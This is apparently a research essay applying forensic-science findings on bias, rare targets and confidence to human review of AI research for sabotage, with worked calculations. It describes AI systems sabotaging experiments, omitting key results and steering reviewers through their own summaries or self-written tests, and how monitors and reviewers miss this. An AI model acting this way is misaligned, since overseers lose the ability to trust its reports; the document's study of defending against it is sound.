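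Fingerprint examiners have worked with such suggestions for decades, because a database search returns a ranked list of candidates. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether the ranking influences them, and a journal article on the experiment followed in 2012. The researchers included 160 marks with altered candidate lists in the ordinary work of 23 examiners, who didn't know about the study. Most lists lacked the matching print. In the others, the researchers placed it first, near the top, near the bottom or last. The examiners made 55,200 comparisons in all.

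Examiners failed to identify 27.4% of the matching prints, but the match's position in the list had no clear overall effect on these misses. The rate was 26.2% when the match came first and 26.3% when it came last, with slightly higher rates in between. Examiners spent the most time on the first candidate. They missed more matches when they compared prints quickly, and a statistical model suggested that in these quick comparisons they were more likely to miss a match further down the list. But examiners chose how long to look, so the experiment can't show that haste caused the errors. Of two follow-up experiments, one found more misses in reordered lists, and the other found no overall effect of order or position.

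False matches were concentrated in the first two places on the lists. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the software had also put the most convincing lookalikes near the top. Dror and Wertheim say a laboratory could easily shuffle the lists, but don't recommend it without knowing whether the ranking helps examiners more than it misleads them.

Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 members of the public to compare a photograph of a criminal with three candidates that facial recognition software had supposedly found. They assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 at random, so the scores had no real connection to the truth. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the face with the highest score 4.21 for similarity on average, and the face with the lowest score 3.20. Yet they were about equally likely to pick each candidate as the criminal, regardless of score.

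In *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), people were equally accurate whether they saw an accurate system's similarity score or only its yes-or-no decision, but the two forms of advice shifted their bias differently.

### AI advice in code and research review

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements and found that 12 participants (37.5%) applied different criteria when code was labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and focused on readability and style, while those who trusted it less checked the logic more closely. A reviewer who has heard that a model is reliable may therefore miss sabotage in the logic.

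AI advice can also be persuasive but wrong. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. When the prompt asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, 35% to 59% of their rejections would be of correct code if one function in ten were faulty. The figure depends on how the researchers determined the right answers. The reviewers raised fewer false alarms when asked only for a verdict. The test did not measure how many people would follow the advice.

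The 2026 audit study by Shenoy and colleagues can't show how AI advice affected its human reviewers, because all of them received it. Each auditor in the main protocol got two audits by Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model, and those in an earlier round got one. The auditors may have done better with this help, or they may have spent their 90 minutes checking the flaws suggested in the AI audits and missed others.

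The scores fit either explanation. With half credit for a partial diagnosis, a single supplied AI audit scored 27.9% on average for major flaws, while people given two of them scored 25.2%. Always choosing the better diagnosis from the two audits would have scored 38.2%, but only someone who knew the answers could do that reliably. The supplied audits fully identified one flaw that no human auditor reported even partially, so people did not simply copy them.

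In another project, people seem more likely to have followed the AI, but this case is also ambiguous. Late in the project, the saboteur compared several learning rates and accidentally exposed that the one in use was too low, which the AI audits pointed out. All five human auditors identified this problem within 30 minutes, but none had found either of the other two major flaws by the end. The AI audits may have narrowed their search. But Shenoy and colleagues also tested several AI models as auditors, and one of those flaws escaped all of them too, so it may have been harder to find.

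### Controlling the order of information

Forensic laboratories can limit contextual bias by having a case manager read the whole file and pass on only what the examiner needs. The case manager can talk to the police and learn about a confession, while the examiner sees only the prints and any relevant facts about how they were collected.

A case manager can't remove everything that biases an examiner, because the examiner needs some of it. A fingerprint examiner has to see the suspect's print eventually, yet the 2011 study by Dror and colleagues found that its presence changed how examiners analysed the mark from the crime scene. Linear sequential unmasking deals with this by having the examiner study the mark alone and record its features before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner then documents any change to the original analysis. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI put more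 emphasis on a linear approach partly because of the circular reasoning in the Mayfield case.

An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts start with the evidence itself, then receive other relevant information in an order that depends on how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. For example, a pathologist examines the body before reading about the case.

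The last safeguard is blind verification, in which a second examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's answer. If a laboratory verifies only declared matches, however, the second examiner can guess that answer, so the case manager needs to send a mixture of matches, exclusions and inconclusive results.

Suppose an AI system has finished an experiment, and the review file contains its own summary, the test results, an earlier approval and a monitor's suspicion score. A laboratory could release the material like this:

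1. The case manager provides the research question, the budget and a list of known logging failures. The reviewer writes down what a sound experiment would need to include.
2. The reviewer opens the code, data and logs and notes anything odd.
3. The test results follow, beginning with tests that the laboratory wrote and ran itself.
4. The reviewer reads the AI's summary, compares its claims with the notes, and records a verdict and any suspected flaw. The review software locks this answer.
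5. The software then shows the suspicion score and any AI audit. The reviewer may change the verdict but must explain why, and both versions stay on record.
6. The earlier approval stays hidden until the reviewer has submitted the final verdict.

The first step is meant to catch omissions. For example, the sabotaged experiment on hidden political bias left out the version of the attack that worked, and only one of four auditors fully identified the omission. Reviewers who list the necessary conditions in advance may be more likely to notice a missing one, although nobody has tested this on AI research.

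The hardest decision is when to show reviewers the AI's summary. They can't ignore it, because a saboteur may misreport sound results, but it is also the saboteur's best chance to steer them. An AI system can describe its own work in whatever way draws least attention to the flaw, whereas a fingerprint suspect doesn't write the examiner's case notes. Test results have a similar weakness if the AI wrote the tests. In a large project, reviewers may need a guide to the files before step two, but the laboratory can generate a plain index that makes no claims about the results.

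An AI audit is worth including because it may point the reviewer to a specific file they would never have opened. Showing the audit late in the review keeps that benefit and shows how often it changes a verdict. Shenoy and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which a weaker AI model repeats the experiment without seeing the original results, then audits the work using its own findings. They have not tested how well this works or what it would cost.

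These safeguards take time. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science* (2019) argues that laboratories should weigh such measures against the risk, as they would with any other business decision. An AI company can automate much of the case manager's job, because review software can easily hide an approval or a score. Blind verification takes a second person's time, so it makes most sense for safety results that important decisions depend on.

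### Varying one item at random

A laboratory can measure how strongly context affects its reviewers by changing only one item in the file. The suspicion score is a good choice because it is easy to change. Suppose 30 reviewers each judge 36 projects, of which 12 contain a planted flaw. For each reviewer, software randomly assigns a third of the planted cases and a third of the honest controls to each of three conditions: no score, a low score or a high score. Each project appears in all three conditions across different reviewers, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

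The scores have no connection with the truth, as in the face-recognition experiment. The results might look like this:

| Score in the file | Planted cases missed | Honest controls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 of 120 (40%) | 48 of 240 (20%) |
| Low | 66 of 120 (55%) | 24 of 240 (10%) |
| High | 36 of 120 (30%) | 72 of 240 (30%) |

In this invented example, seeing a low score halves reviewers' false alarms but raises their miss rate by 15 percentage points. They can still tell sabotaged projects from honest ones about as well as before, but they demand more evidence before flagging a project. If misses had risen and false alarms had not fallen, less careful reading would be the likelier explanation.

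Random scores can measure how strongly reviewers respond to a monitor, but not whether a real monitor's scores are worth showing. The laboratory can test this by comparing reviews done with the monitor's actual scores to reviews done without scores. It should report the reviewers' miss rate separately for planted flaws that the monitor flagged and those it didn't, because helpful scores on the first group could hide the harm from falsely reassuring scores on the second. Giving AI audits to a random half of the reviewers and making the same comparison would answer the question that the 2026 study left open.

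Reviewers should agree beforehand that some information in test files may be false, and the testers should tell them afterwards which scores were invented. False scores must never appear on real work, where a reassuring score could lead reviewers to miss actual sabotage. The testers should also ask reviewers what they thought the test was about. Stewart and Kukucka excluded seven of their 156 recruits for guessing the study's purpose.

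The software should record exactly what each reviewer saw and when. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares AI reviewers that receive a document and its requirements with others that receive only the document, using 30 documents with five planted defects each. Its first version misstated what two groups of reviewers had received, and a later version corrected the description to match the experiment's code.

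## When sabotage is rare

Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors to expect sabotage in half of the projects, and a third of the projects in the earlier specification contain it. Ordinary work probably contains far less. When sabotage is that rare, most of the reviewers' flags will be wrong even if their miss and false-alarm rates stay the same. Those rates will probably change too, because people tend to miss a larger share of what they seldom see.

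### What a flag is worth

Call the prevalence p, the hit rate h (one minus the miss rate) and the false-alarm rate f. Out of N cases, pN contain sabotage, and reviewers flag hpN of them. The other (1 − p)N cases are honest, and reviewers flag f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags gives

share of flags that are right = ph ÷ [ph + (1 − p)f]

The same reasoning gives the risk that remains after a clearance:

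share of clearances that are wrong = p(1 − h) ÷ [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With a threshold of 50% suspicion, the auditors in the 2026 study flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments, a hit rate of 54.5%, and 17 of 49 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 34.7%. Within the study, 30 of the 47 flags (64%) were right.

Suppose a laboratory reviews 10,000 projects, of which 100 contain sabotage. Reviewers with the same rates would flag about 55 of the sabotaged projects and about 3,435 of the honest ones, so only 1.6% of the flagged projects would contain sabotage. They would clear the other 45 sabotaged projects along with 6,465 honest ones. A cleared project would still have about a 0.7% chance of containing sabotage, compared with 1% before review. Reporting that 99.3% of cleared projects were honest could therefore make the review seem more effective than it was, because 99% of all the projects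 were honest to begin with.

The table below repeats the calculation at other levels of prevalence. It also includes an imaginary, much better reviewer who misses only 10% of sabotaged projects and flags only 1% of honest ones.

| Prevalence | Audit study: flags that are right | Audit study: clearances that are wrong | Better reviewer: flags that are right | Better reviewer: clearances that are wrong |
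|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 41% | 99% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 15% | 7.2% | 91% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 0.70% | 48% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.16% | 0.07% | 8.3% | 0.01% |

Even the better reviewer's flags are wrong about half the time at 1% prevalence, and about eleven times in twelve at 0.1%. A flag multiplies the odds of sabotage by h ÷ f, which is about 1.6 for the auditors and 90 for the better reviewer. At 1% prevalence, the odds start at 1 to 99, so h ÷ f must reach 99 before a flag is as likely to be right as wrong. Thompson estimated a much higher ratio, about 500, for a match declared by a fingerprint examiner.

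A stricter threshold would not have solved the auditors' problem. At 70% suspicion, they flagged 12 sabotaged assignments and 10 honest ones. At those rates, if 1% of assignments were sabotaged, only 1.1% of flags would be correct. At 90%, they flagged two sabotaged assignments and no honest ones, but the sample is too small to establish that false alarms are rare. Even a false-alarm rate as high as 6% would produce none in 49 audits of honest assignments about one time in twenty. Shenoy and colleagues sensibly decline to extrapolate from the 90% result.

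The flags do help find sabotage. The 3,490 flagged projects include 55 sabotaged ones, whereas a random selection of 3,490 from the laboratory's 10,000 projects would include 35 on average. But checking every flagged project for another 90 minutes would take more than 5,000 hours, and the laboratory would still have cleared 45 sabotaged projects.

All these figures assume that auditors would behave the same way if sabotage were rare. Shenoy and colleagues make a similar calculation for rare sabotage and call it an illustration for this reason. Experiments on other search tasks suggest that the assumption is wrong.

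### How rarity changes the searcher

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for targets in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and breast cancer.

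*The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison* (Growns, Dunn and colleagues, 2022) reports the closest forensic experiment, which recruited 116 forensic science students and 108 people with no forensic training. Each participant judged 100 pairs of fingerprints and learned after every pair whether their answer was right. For some participants, half of the pairs came from different people, while for others only a tenth did.

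| | Half of pairs are non-matches | A tenth of pairs are non-matches |
|---|---|---|
| Non-matches wrongly called matches | 45% | 70% |
| Matches wrongly called non-matches | 29% | 13% |

Non-matches were rare in this experiment, so the error that became more common was calling one a match. In sabotage review, sabotaged projects are rare, and the corresponding error is missing one. Students and novices showed the effect to the same degree, although the students were slightly better at telling the prints apart. Only half of the students had any fingerprint training, averaging about five months, and Growns and colleagues did not test working examiners.

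Growns and colleagues found that participants changed how much evidence they wanted before giving each answer, but found no reliable change in sensitivity, which is the ability to tell matching prints from non-matching ones.

Signal detection theory describes this with two overlapping curves, one showing how much suspicion honest projects arouse in a reviewer and the other showing the same for sabotaged projects. Sabotaged projects arouse more on average, but some honest ones look worse than some sabotaged ones. The reviewer flags every project above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Moving it doesn't change the reviewer's sensitivity, which is the distance between the centres of the two curves.

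In the fingerprint experiment, the threshold moved by 0.66 standard deviations. Suppose the auditors of the 2026 study raised theirs by the same amount, and their suspicion followed normal curves of equal width for sabotaged and unsabotaged projects. Their miss rate would rise from 45% to 71%, and their false-alarm rate would fall from 35% to 15%. In the laboratory with 10,000 projects, they would catch 29 of the 100 sabotaged ones instead of 55. The share of flags that were correct would rise only from 1.6% to 2.0%.

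Raising the threshold for flagging a project makes sense if the aim is to be right as often as possible, because an odd learning rate is more likely to be a typo when almost nobody commits sabotage. But a laboratory that considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm should want a project flagged whenever its chance of sabotage exceeds about 0.1%. Reviewers who try to give the most probable answer would clear nearly all such projects.

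Rarity also makes people stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which, when targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each picture and decided more quickly that no target was present. This may matter more in sabotage review, where a project can contain hundreds of files. A reviewer who has found no sabotage for a year may close a project after 20 minutes, and changing their threshold for reporting sabotage would not help them find a flaw in a file they never opened.

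Some of the laboratory effect may come from habit. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who press the "nothing there" key hundreds of times can start pressing it automatically. A reviewer who writes a report after an hour and a half of work is unlikely to make that kind of slip. But habit probably isn't the main cause, since Growns and colleagues list letting people correct their answers among the remedies that have largely failed.

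How often each particular target appears also matters. In the phone game Airport Scanner, players search X-ray images of bags for forbidden items. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches and found a logarithmic relationship between an item's frequency and how often players detected it. Players found 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of bags but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so frequency might not explain the whole gap. The finding still matters for sabotage, which takes many forms, each rarer than sabotage in general.

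### Evidence from professionals

In the most realistic experiment, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, 2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a single session of about three hours.

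The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary work but 12% of the same cancers in the session. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. The false alarm rate was 27% in the session and 20% in ordinary work, a difference that chance could explain.

The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. In the session, the radiologists knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and so should have missed less there. Evidence from disguised laboratory samples suggests the opposite, since people often take more care when they know they are being tested. The 18-point gap therefore probably combines the effects of rarity and of knowing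 about the study. A laboratory shouldn't correct its miss rate for each effect as if the two simply added up.

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues had 22 experienced radiologists read the same 30 chest X-rays twice. Fifteen of the images were abnormal, but before each reading the researchers told the radiologists to expect a number they had chosen, such as 9 or 15. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists accurately identify abnormalities, ignore expectations* reports that this number did not affect accuracy, although the radiologists' eyes moved more when they expected more abnormalities.

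This result is weaker evidence against the low-prevalence effect than it may seem. Half of the images were abnormal regardless of the rate the researchers announced, so the radiologists never experienced a low rate of abnormal images. An announced rate of 9 in 30 is also much higher than 1 in 100. The experiment suggests that just telling reviewers how common sabotage is may have little effect.

Other research on radiologists can be compatible with the mammography study, despite an apparent conflict. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change the AUROC. A later analysis of the same data found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted. A shift in their threshold would produce both results, because AUROC depends only on how people rank the cases.

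*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which 1% to 30% of displays contained a target and searches in which about half did. When targets were rare, the threshold for reporting a target was higher by 1.8 times the standard deviation between participants, which is a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The threshold moved further when the gap in prevalence was wider, and professionals and novices did not differ significantly.

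The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often means that studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because they lacked the data. Few of the experiments tested prevalence below 1%, and real sabotage may well be that rare.

Feedback made the effect stronger. When people learn after each search whether they were right, they are repeatedly told that "nothing there" was correct, which seems to teach them to expect nothing. In some experiments on matching faces, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback. When clear examples become rare, people sorting items into categories without feedback sometimes do the opposite and begin to count doubtful ones, which is called prevalence-induced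 concept change. Reviewers who never see real sabotage could similarly start to describe ordinary bugs as sabotage.

Reviewers of AI work are likely to find out when they flag an honest project, because somebody investigates and tells them, but they may hear nothing when they clear a sabotaged one. This would probably raise their threshold for flagging a project, but that is an inference from the experiments, which didn't test it.

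### What a test at even odds can show

A test with sabotage in half of its cases should measure reasonably well how reliably reviewers can tell sabotage from honest work, but it should also make them more willing to flag a case than they would be when sabotage is rare. The 2026 study's AUROC of 0.59 is therefore a better guide to ordinary work than its 45% miss rate, which is probably too low, or its 35% false-alarm rate, which is probably too high. These corrections can't be quantified yet because the experiments behind them used pictures that people judge in seconds or minutes. If reviewers of long projects also stop reading earlier when sabotage is rare, the AUROC could fall too.

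Since rarity mainly changes reviewers' threshold for suspicion, a laboratory can rely less on that threshold. It can send the most suspicious tenth of each month's projects for a further check, instead of acting on every score above 50. If reviewers gradually become less suspicious of everything, the same projects still rank highest. This only helps if reviewers can rank projects well.

To measure the shift directly, the testers need to keep the scored cases fixed and vary only the filler around them. Suppose 60 reviewers each judge 80 short code changes over several weeks, at 15 minutes per change. Every reviewer gets the same eight scored cases, four with planted flaws and four honest controls, in the same positions. The other 72 changes are filler. For a random half of the reviewers, 36 of the filler changes also contain planted flaws, so sabotage makes up half of what they see. For the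 rest, all the filler is honest, so sabotage makes up 5%. The first 20 changes are all filler, to give reviewers time to get used to how often flaws occur.

The testers then compare the two groups on the eight shared cases only. In an invented example, the group that often sees sabotage misses 36 of 120 planted cases (30%) and flags 24 of 120 honest ones (20%). The group that rarely sees it misses 60 of the planted cases (50%) and flags 11 of the honest ones (9%). Both groups are about equally able to tell sabotaged changes from honest ones, so the threshold for flagging a change has moved. If misses had risen while false alarms stayed at 20%, shallower reading would be a likelier explanation, and the time spent on each change would help confirm it.

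Both groups should get the same feedback as in ordinary work, because the meta-analysis suggests that extra feedback would exaggerate the difference. The testers could also tell a random half of each group the true proportion, to separate the effect of being told it from the effect of experience.

A declared test of this kind can't realistically use a sabotage rate as low as 1%, since each reviewer would have to judge 400 changes to see four planted ones. Hidden tests can go that low, as the mammography study did, because ordinary work supplies the honest cases. A laboratory could hide the same planted cases in two teams' work and add more planted flaws to only one team's. Neither team would know which cases were tests, which avoids the main weakness of the mammography comparison.

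### Planting cases to make sabotage less rare

Airports already make threats artificially more frequent. Software called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, and tells screeners who spot it that the threat was fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) explains that many countries require the system, mainly for training and for monitoring individual screeners. Detection rose at airports that adopted it, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell which settings work best.

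Experiments provide some evidence that planting cases can improve detection. In a 2013 experiment, newly trained airport screeners searched five sets of bags, and weapons were common only in the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help searchers find rare targets, including slowing their responses and having them work in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

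Becker and colleagues spread the extra targets out instead. Students searched 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in a tenth of them. When the researchers mixed in 50 more displays that all contained a T, the students found more targets in the original 250, with no increase in false alarms. In a later version with eye tracking, detection rose from 68% to 76%.

The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for either a T or an O and every planted target was a T, they became no better at finding an O. Eye tracking showed that planted targets drew people's eyes towards similar shapes. This is a serious limit for sabotage review, because a laboratory that plants only coding errors may train its reviewers to look for coding errors when the actual sabotage is leaving out an experiment that would have changed the conclusion. Testers need to plant many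 kinds of flaws and should keep adding new ones. Letters are much simpler than research projects, so a varied set of flaws might also teach reviewers to be more suspicious in general, but nobody has shown that it does.

Planted targets helped even without feedback, though people performed better overall with it. It therefore seems worth telling reviewers about each planted flaw they missed, but confirming every routine clearance might strengthen their expectation that there is nothing to find. The benefit of planting cases is not settled in medicine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

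A test programme of ordinary size would not raise the prevalence of sabotage much. Suppose a team completes 2,000 reviews a year and 1% of the projects contain sabotage. If the testers add 100 hidden cases, half of them sabotaged, prevalence rises to 3.3%. Reaching 10% would require adding 200 sabotaged cases, which would take 300 hours to review at 90 minutes each, not counting the work of making them or any honest controls.

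Planting cases also doesn't change how rare sabotage is in the real work, which is all that remains once the testers remove their own cases. If the programme lowered the threshold by 0.66 standard deviations, as in the earlier example, the laboratory with 10,000 real projects would catch about 25 more sabotaged ones and raise about 2,000 more false alarms. That is roughly 80 false alarms, or 120 hours of checking, for each additional catch. That much checking may be reasonable for safety results that decide whether a company releases a model, but it is hard to justify for routine code.

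## How well reviewers judge their own accuracy

Rechecking everything reviewers clear would take even more effort than investigating everything they flag. A laboratory would therefore like to recheck just the work that reviewers feel unsure about, but this helps only if reviewers tend to feel unsure when they are wrong.

Reviewers can be overconfident in three ways. They may believe that human review seldom misses sabotage, that they miss less than their colleagues do, or that a particular project is almost certainly clean. A reviewer can be wrong about the first two and still know which of their own verdicts were unreliable. A laboratory can use only confidence in individual verdicts to choose which projects to recheck, but the other two beliefs may determine whether it tests its reviewers at all.

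### Beliefs about the field

In *Perceptions and Estimates of Error Rates in Forensic Science*, Murrie, Gardner and colleagues (2019) surveyed 183 practising analysts at the start of five training programmes in the United States. They first explained false positives and false negatives, then asked how often each occurs in the analyst's own discipline. Analysts chose from 14 options, from about one time in two to "such an error is impossible".

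| Answer | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion or rarer, including "impossible" | 38% | 22% |
| "Impossible" | 10% | 6% |

Murrie and colleagues describe the analysts' error-rate estimates as widely divergent and some as unrealistically low. No black-box study has measured an error rate anywhere near one in a billion. When asked where their estimates came from, 78.7% of the analysts gave no source.

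Some analysts may have been thinking of the chance that an unrelated person has the same DNA profile, which DNA reports often state and which can be below one in a billion. That figure doesn't include the chance that somebody swaps two samples. The largest group of analysts worked in forensic biology, which includes DNA, and typically gave lower estimates than those who compare patterns such as fingerprints.

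Firearms examiners gave more realistic answers. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* (Scurich, Garrett and Thompson, 2022) analysed 79 responses to a survey posted on a professional association's members' forum. About 36% of respondents left blank a question about the industry-wide false positive rate, and the rest gave a median estimate of 1%, close to the 0.66% and 0.93% that Monson and colleagues measured. But individual estimates ranged from 0.01% to 10%, and only 30 of the 79 respondents named any error-rate study they had read. The question covered only false matches, so the answers don't show how often examiners think they miss a true one.

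### Comparing oneself with colleagues

In 2017, Kukucka and colleagues surveyed 403 forensic examiners from 21 countries about bias. Many believed that bias affects other examiners but not themselves, a pattern psychologists call the bias blind spot. Reviewers with this belief have little reason to accept safeguards such as hiding a colleague's approval from them. One examiner in the firearms survey wrote, "Nothing impacts the quality of my work", while others listed backlogs, old microscopes and damaged evidence as factors.

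People have some idea of how accurate they are. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* compared people's average confidence on a face-matching test with their accuracy. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 among trained examiners and 0.54 among super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.29 means that the more confident of two randomly chosen examiners is also the more accurate about 65% of the time. *Face matching and metacognition* also describes people's insight into their own face-matching ability as moderate. Asking reviewers how accurate they are is therefore more informative than guessing, but much less informative than testing them.

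Experience may not be a better guide to a reviewer's accuracy. Fifteen auditors in the 2026 study by Shenoy and colleagues reported their background in machine learning and AI safety, and neither was clearly related to how many major flaws they identified. Some experience categories contained only one or two people, so the study can't exclude even a large benefit from experience. Shenoy and colleagues still think auditors with more experience of AI safety research might do significantly better.

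### Calibration and the Brier score

Reviewers are well calibrated if about 70% of the projects they rate as 70% likely to contain sabotage actually do, and the same holds for their other ratings. One project can't show this, because it either contains sabotage or doesn't. The Brier score combines many ratings into one number:

Brier score = average of (s − y)²

Here s is the suspicion rating written as a fraction, and y is 1 for a sabotaged project and 0 for an honest one. Lower is better. Suppose a reviewer rates four projects:

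| Project | Rating | Truth | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Sabotaged | 0.04 |
| B | 30% | Sabotaged | 0.49 |
| C | 60% | Honest | 0.36 |
| D | 10% | Honest | 0.01 |

The average is 0.225, slightly better than the 0.25 the reviewer would get by answering 50% every time. But one confident miss can outweigh several good judgements. If the reviewer had rated project B at 5%, the squared error for that project would be 0.90 and the average would rise to 0.328.

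Reviewers can't improve their expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If a reviewer believes the chance of sabotage is q but writes s, the expected score is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when s equals q.

Good calibration isn't enough. In a test where half of the projects contain sabotage, a reviewer who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the laboratory choose between projects. The Brier score to beat also depends on prevalence. Always answering with the true prevalence p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of the projects contain sabotage but only 0.09 when a tenth do. A score of 0.09 would therefore be excellent in the first test, but in the second a reviewer could get it by answering 10% for every project.

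### The auditors' ratings

Shenoy and colleagues asked their auditors for a rating after 30, 60 and 90 minutes of work. The mean Brier score improved from 0.283 to 0.267 and then 0.264, but it stayed worse than the 0.250 that auditors would have scored by always answering 50%.

Of the 104 final ratings, 62 were on the correct side of 50%. In the 93 audits that followed the main protocol, the median Brier score was about 0.19, but a minority of confident but wrong ratings raised the average above 0.25.

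The counts that Shenoy and colleagues give for different thresholds can be regrouped to show how often each range of ratings was right:

| Final rating | Assignments | Sabotaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29% | 23 | 10 (43%) |
| 30–49% | 34 | 15 (44%) |
| 50–69% | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| 70–100% | 22 | 12 (55%) |

Auditors were too sure at both ends of the scale. If they had been well calibrated, the share in the last column of each row would fall within the range in the first. The groups are small, and the same people and projects recur in them, so the true shares could be quite different. But nothing in the table suggests that strong opinions were more reliable than mild ones. The first row is the most worrying for a laboratory, which would approve those 23 projects with the least hesitation.

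Auditors also named up to five suspected flaws per project and gave a confidence for each. On sabotaged projects, 64 of these suggestions matched a planted flaw and 195 did not. Median confidence was 30% for the matches and 20% for the rest. About a quarter of the suggestions were right, so these confidence levels weren't especially inflated, but they barely distinguished correct suggestions from incorrect ones. On honest projects, no suggestion could match a planted flaw, so even 20% confidence was too high.

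Some auditors found a flaw but later dropped it. Of 22 flaws that they had fully identified after 30 minutes, only 13 still counted as fully identified after 90 minutes, although inconsistent grading could explain some of the losses. In a second sabotaged version of the experiment on hidden political bias, the saboteur had left out a permitted technique that made the attack work. One of three auditors fully identified the omission, but all three rated sabotage as less than 50% likely, so that auditor's overall rating alone would not have shown the correct diagnosis.

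### Experts who are cautious when wrong

Some specialists judge their own accuracy much better. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) compared 16 forensic face examiners with 37 super-recognisers. They judged 20 difficult pairs of photographs on a scale from −5 (different people) to 5 (same person), with 0 meaning inconclusive. Both groups were about equally accurate overall, but 31.8% of the super-recognisers' errors were "same person" answers at 4 or 5, and the examiners made no such errors. The examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for the super-recognisers.

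This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only seven pairs showed different people, so the examiners had 112 chances to make a confident false match. Even if they made such errors about 2.7% of the time, they would have a 5% chance of making none in 112 independent answers. The examiners also reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, compared with 1.1 hours for the super-recognisers. Their caution guarded against false matches, the error people in their profession fear most. Reviewers of AI work would need to be equally cautious about clearing a project.

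Towler and colleagues attribute caution to training and experience, because police super-recognisers were even more inclined to answer "same person" than super-recognisers from the general public. Evidently, working where mistakes have serious consequences isn't enough to make people careful.

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A reviewer might therefore doubt a correct verdict on a simple coding error and be too sure of a verdict on a project with a subtle design flaw. These errors could then cancel out in an average and make the reviewer look well calibrated, so testers should check calibration separately at each level of difficulty.

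### What feedback can and cannot do

In a classic experiment, people answered 35 general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Half of them learned how they had done on the first five, where accuracy was close to chance, and that half was less overconfident on the remaining 30. A later study found that feedback helps people adjust their confidence but doesn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (Rath, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) reviews both studies.

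Ordinary review gives reviewers almost no such feedback about their misses. They may treat a colleague's agreement as feedback instead. In the firearms survey, 72.4% of examiners said that the person who verifies their work "rarely" disagrees with them, and another 22.4% said "never".

The auditors in the 2026 study had much better feedback. After each audit, they learned whether the project was sabotaged and read a description of the planted flaws. Their Brier scores and their identification of major flaws did not improve as they completed more audits. But nobody completed more than ten, many completed only a few, and later audits involved different projects. The result is too uncertain to show that practice doesn't help.

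The proposed filler-control method would build feedback into forensic casework. The examiner compares a crime-scene print with the suspect's print and several "fillers", prints known to come from innocent people, without knowing which is which. Matching the crime-scene print to a filler is always an error, and the examiner learns of it at once, which should teach them to be less confident.

Rath and colleagues tested this idea on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. After a short training video, each person judged eight sets of prints, half of which contained a match. Some saw only the suspect's print, and others saw it with three fillers. Overconfidence here is average confidence minus the share of correct answers among declared matches, so 0.28 means confidence was 28 percentage points too high.

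| | Undergraduates: suspect only | Undergraduates: with fillers | Forensic students: suspect only | Forensic students: with fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence in declared matches | 0.006 | 0.28 | −0.05 | 0.28 |
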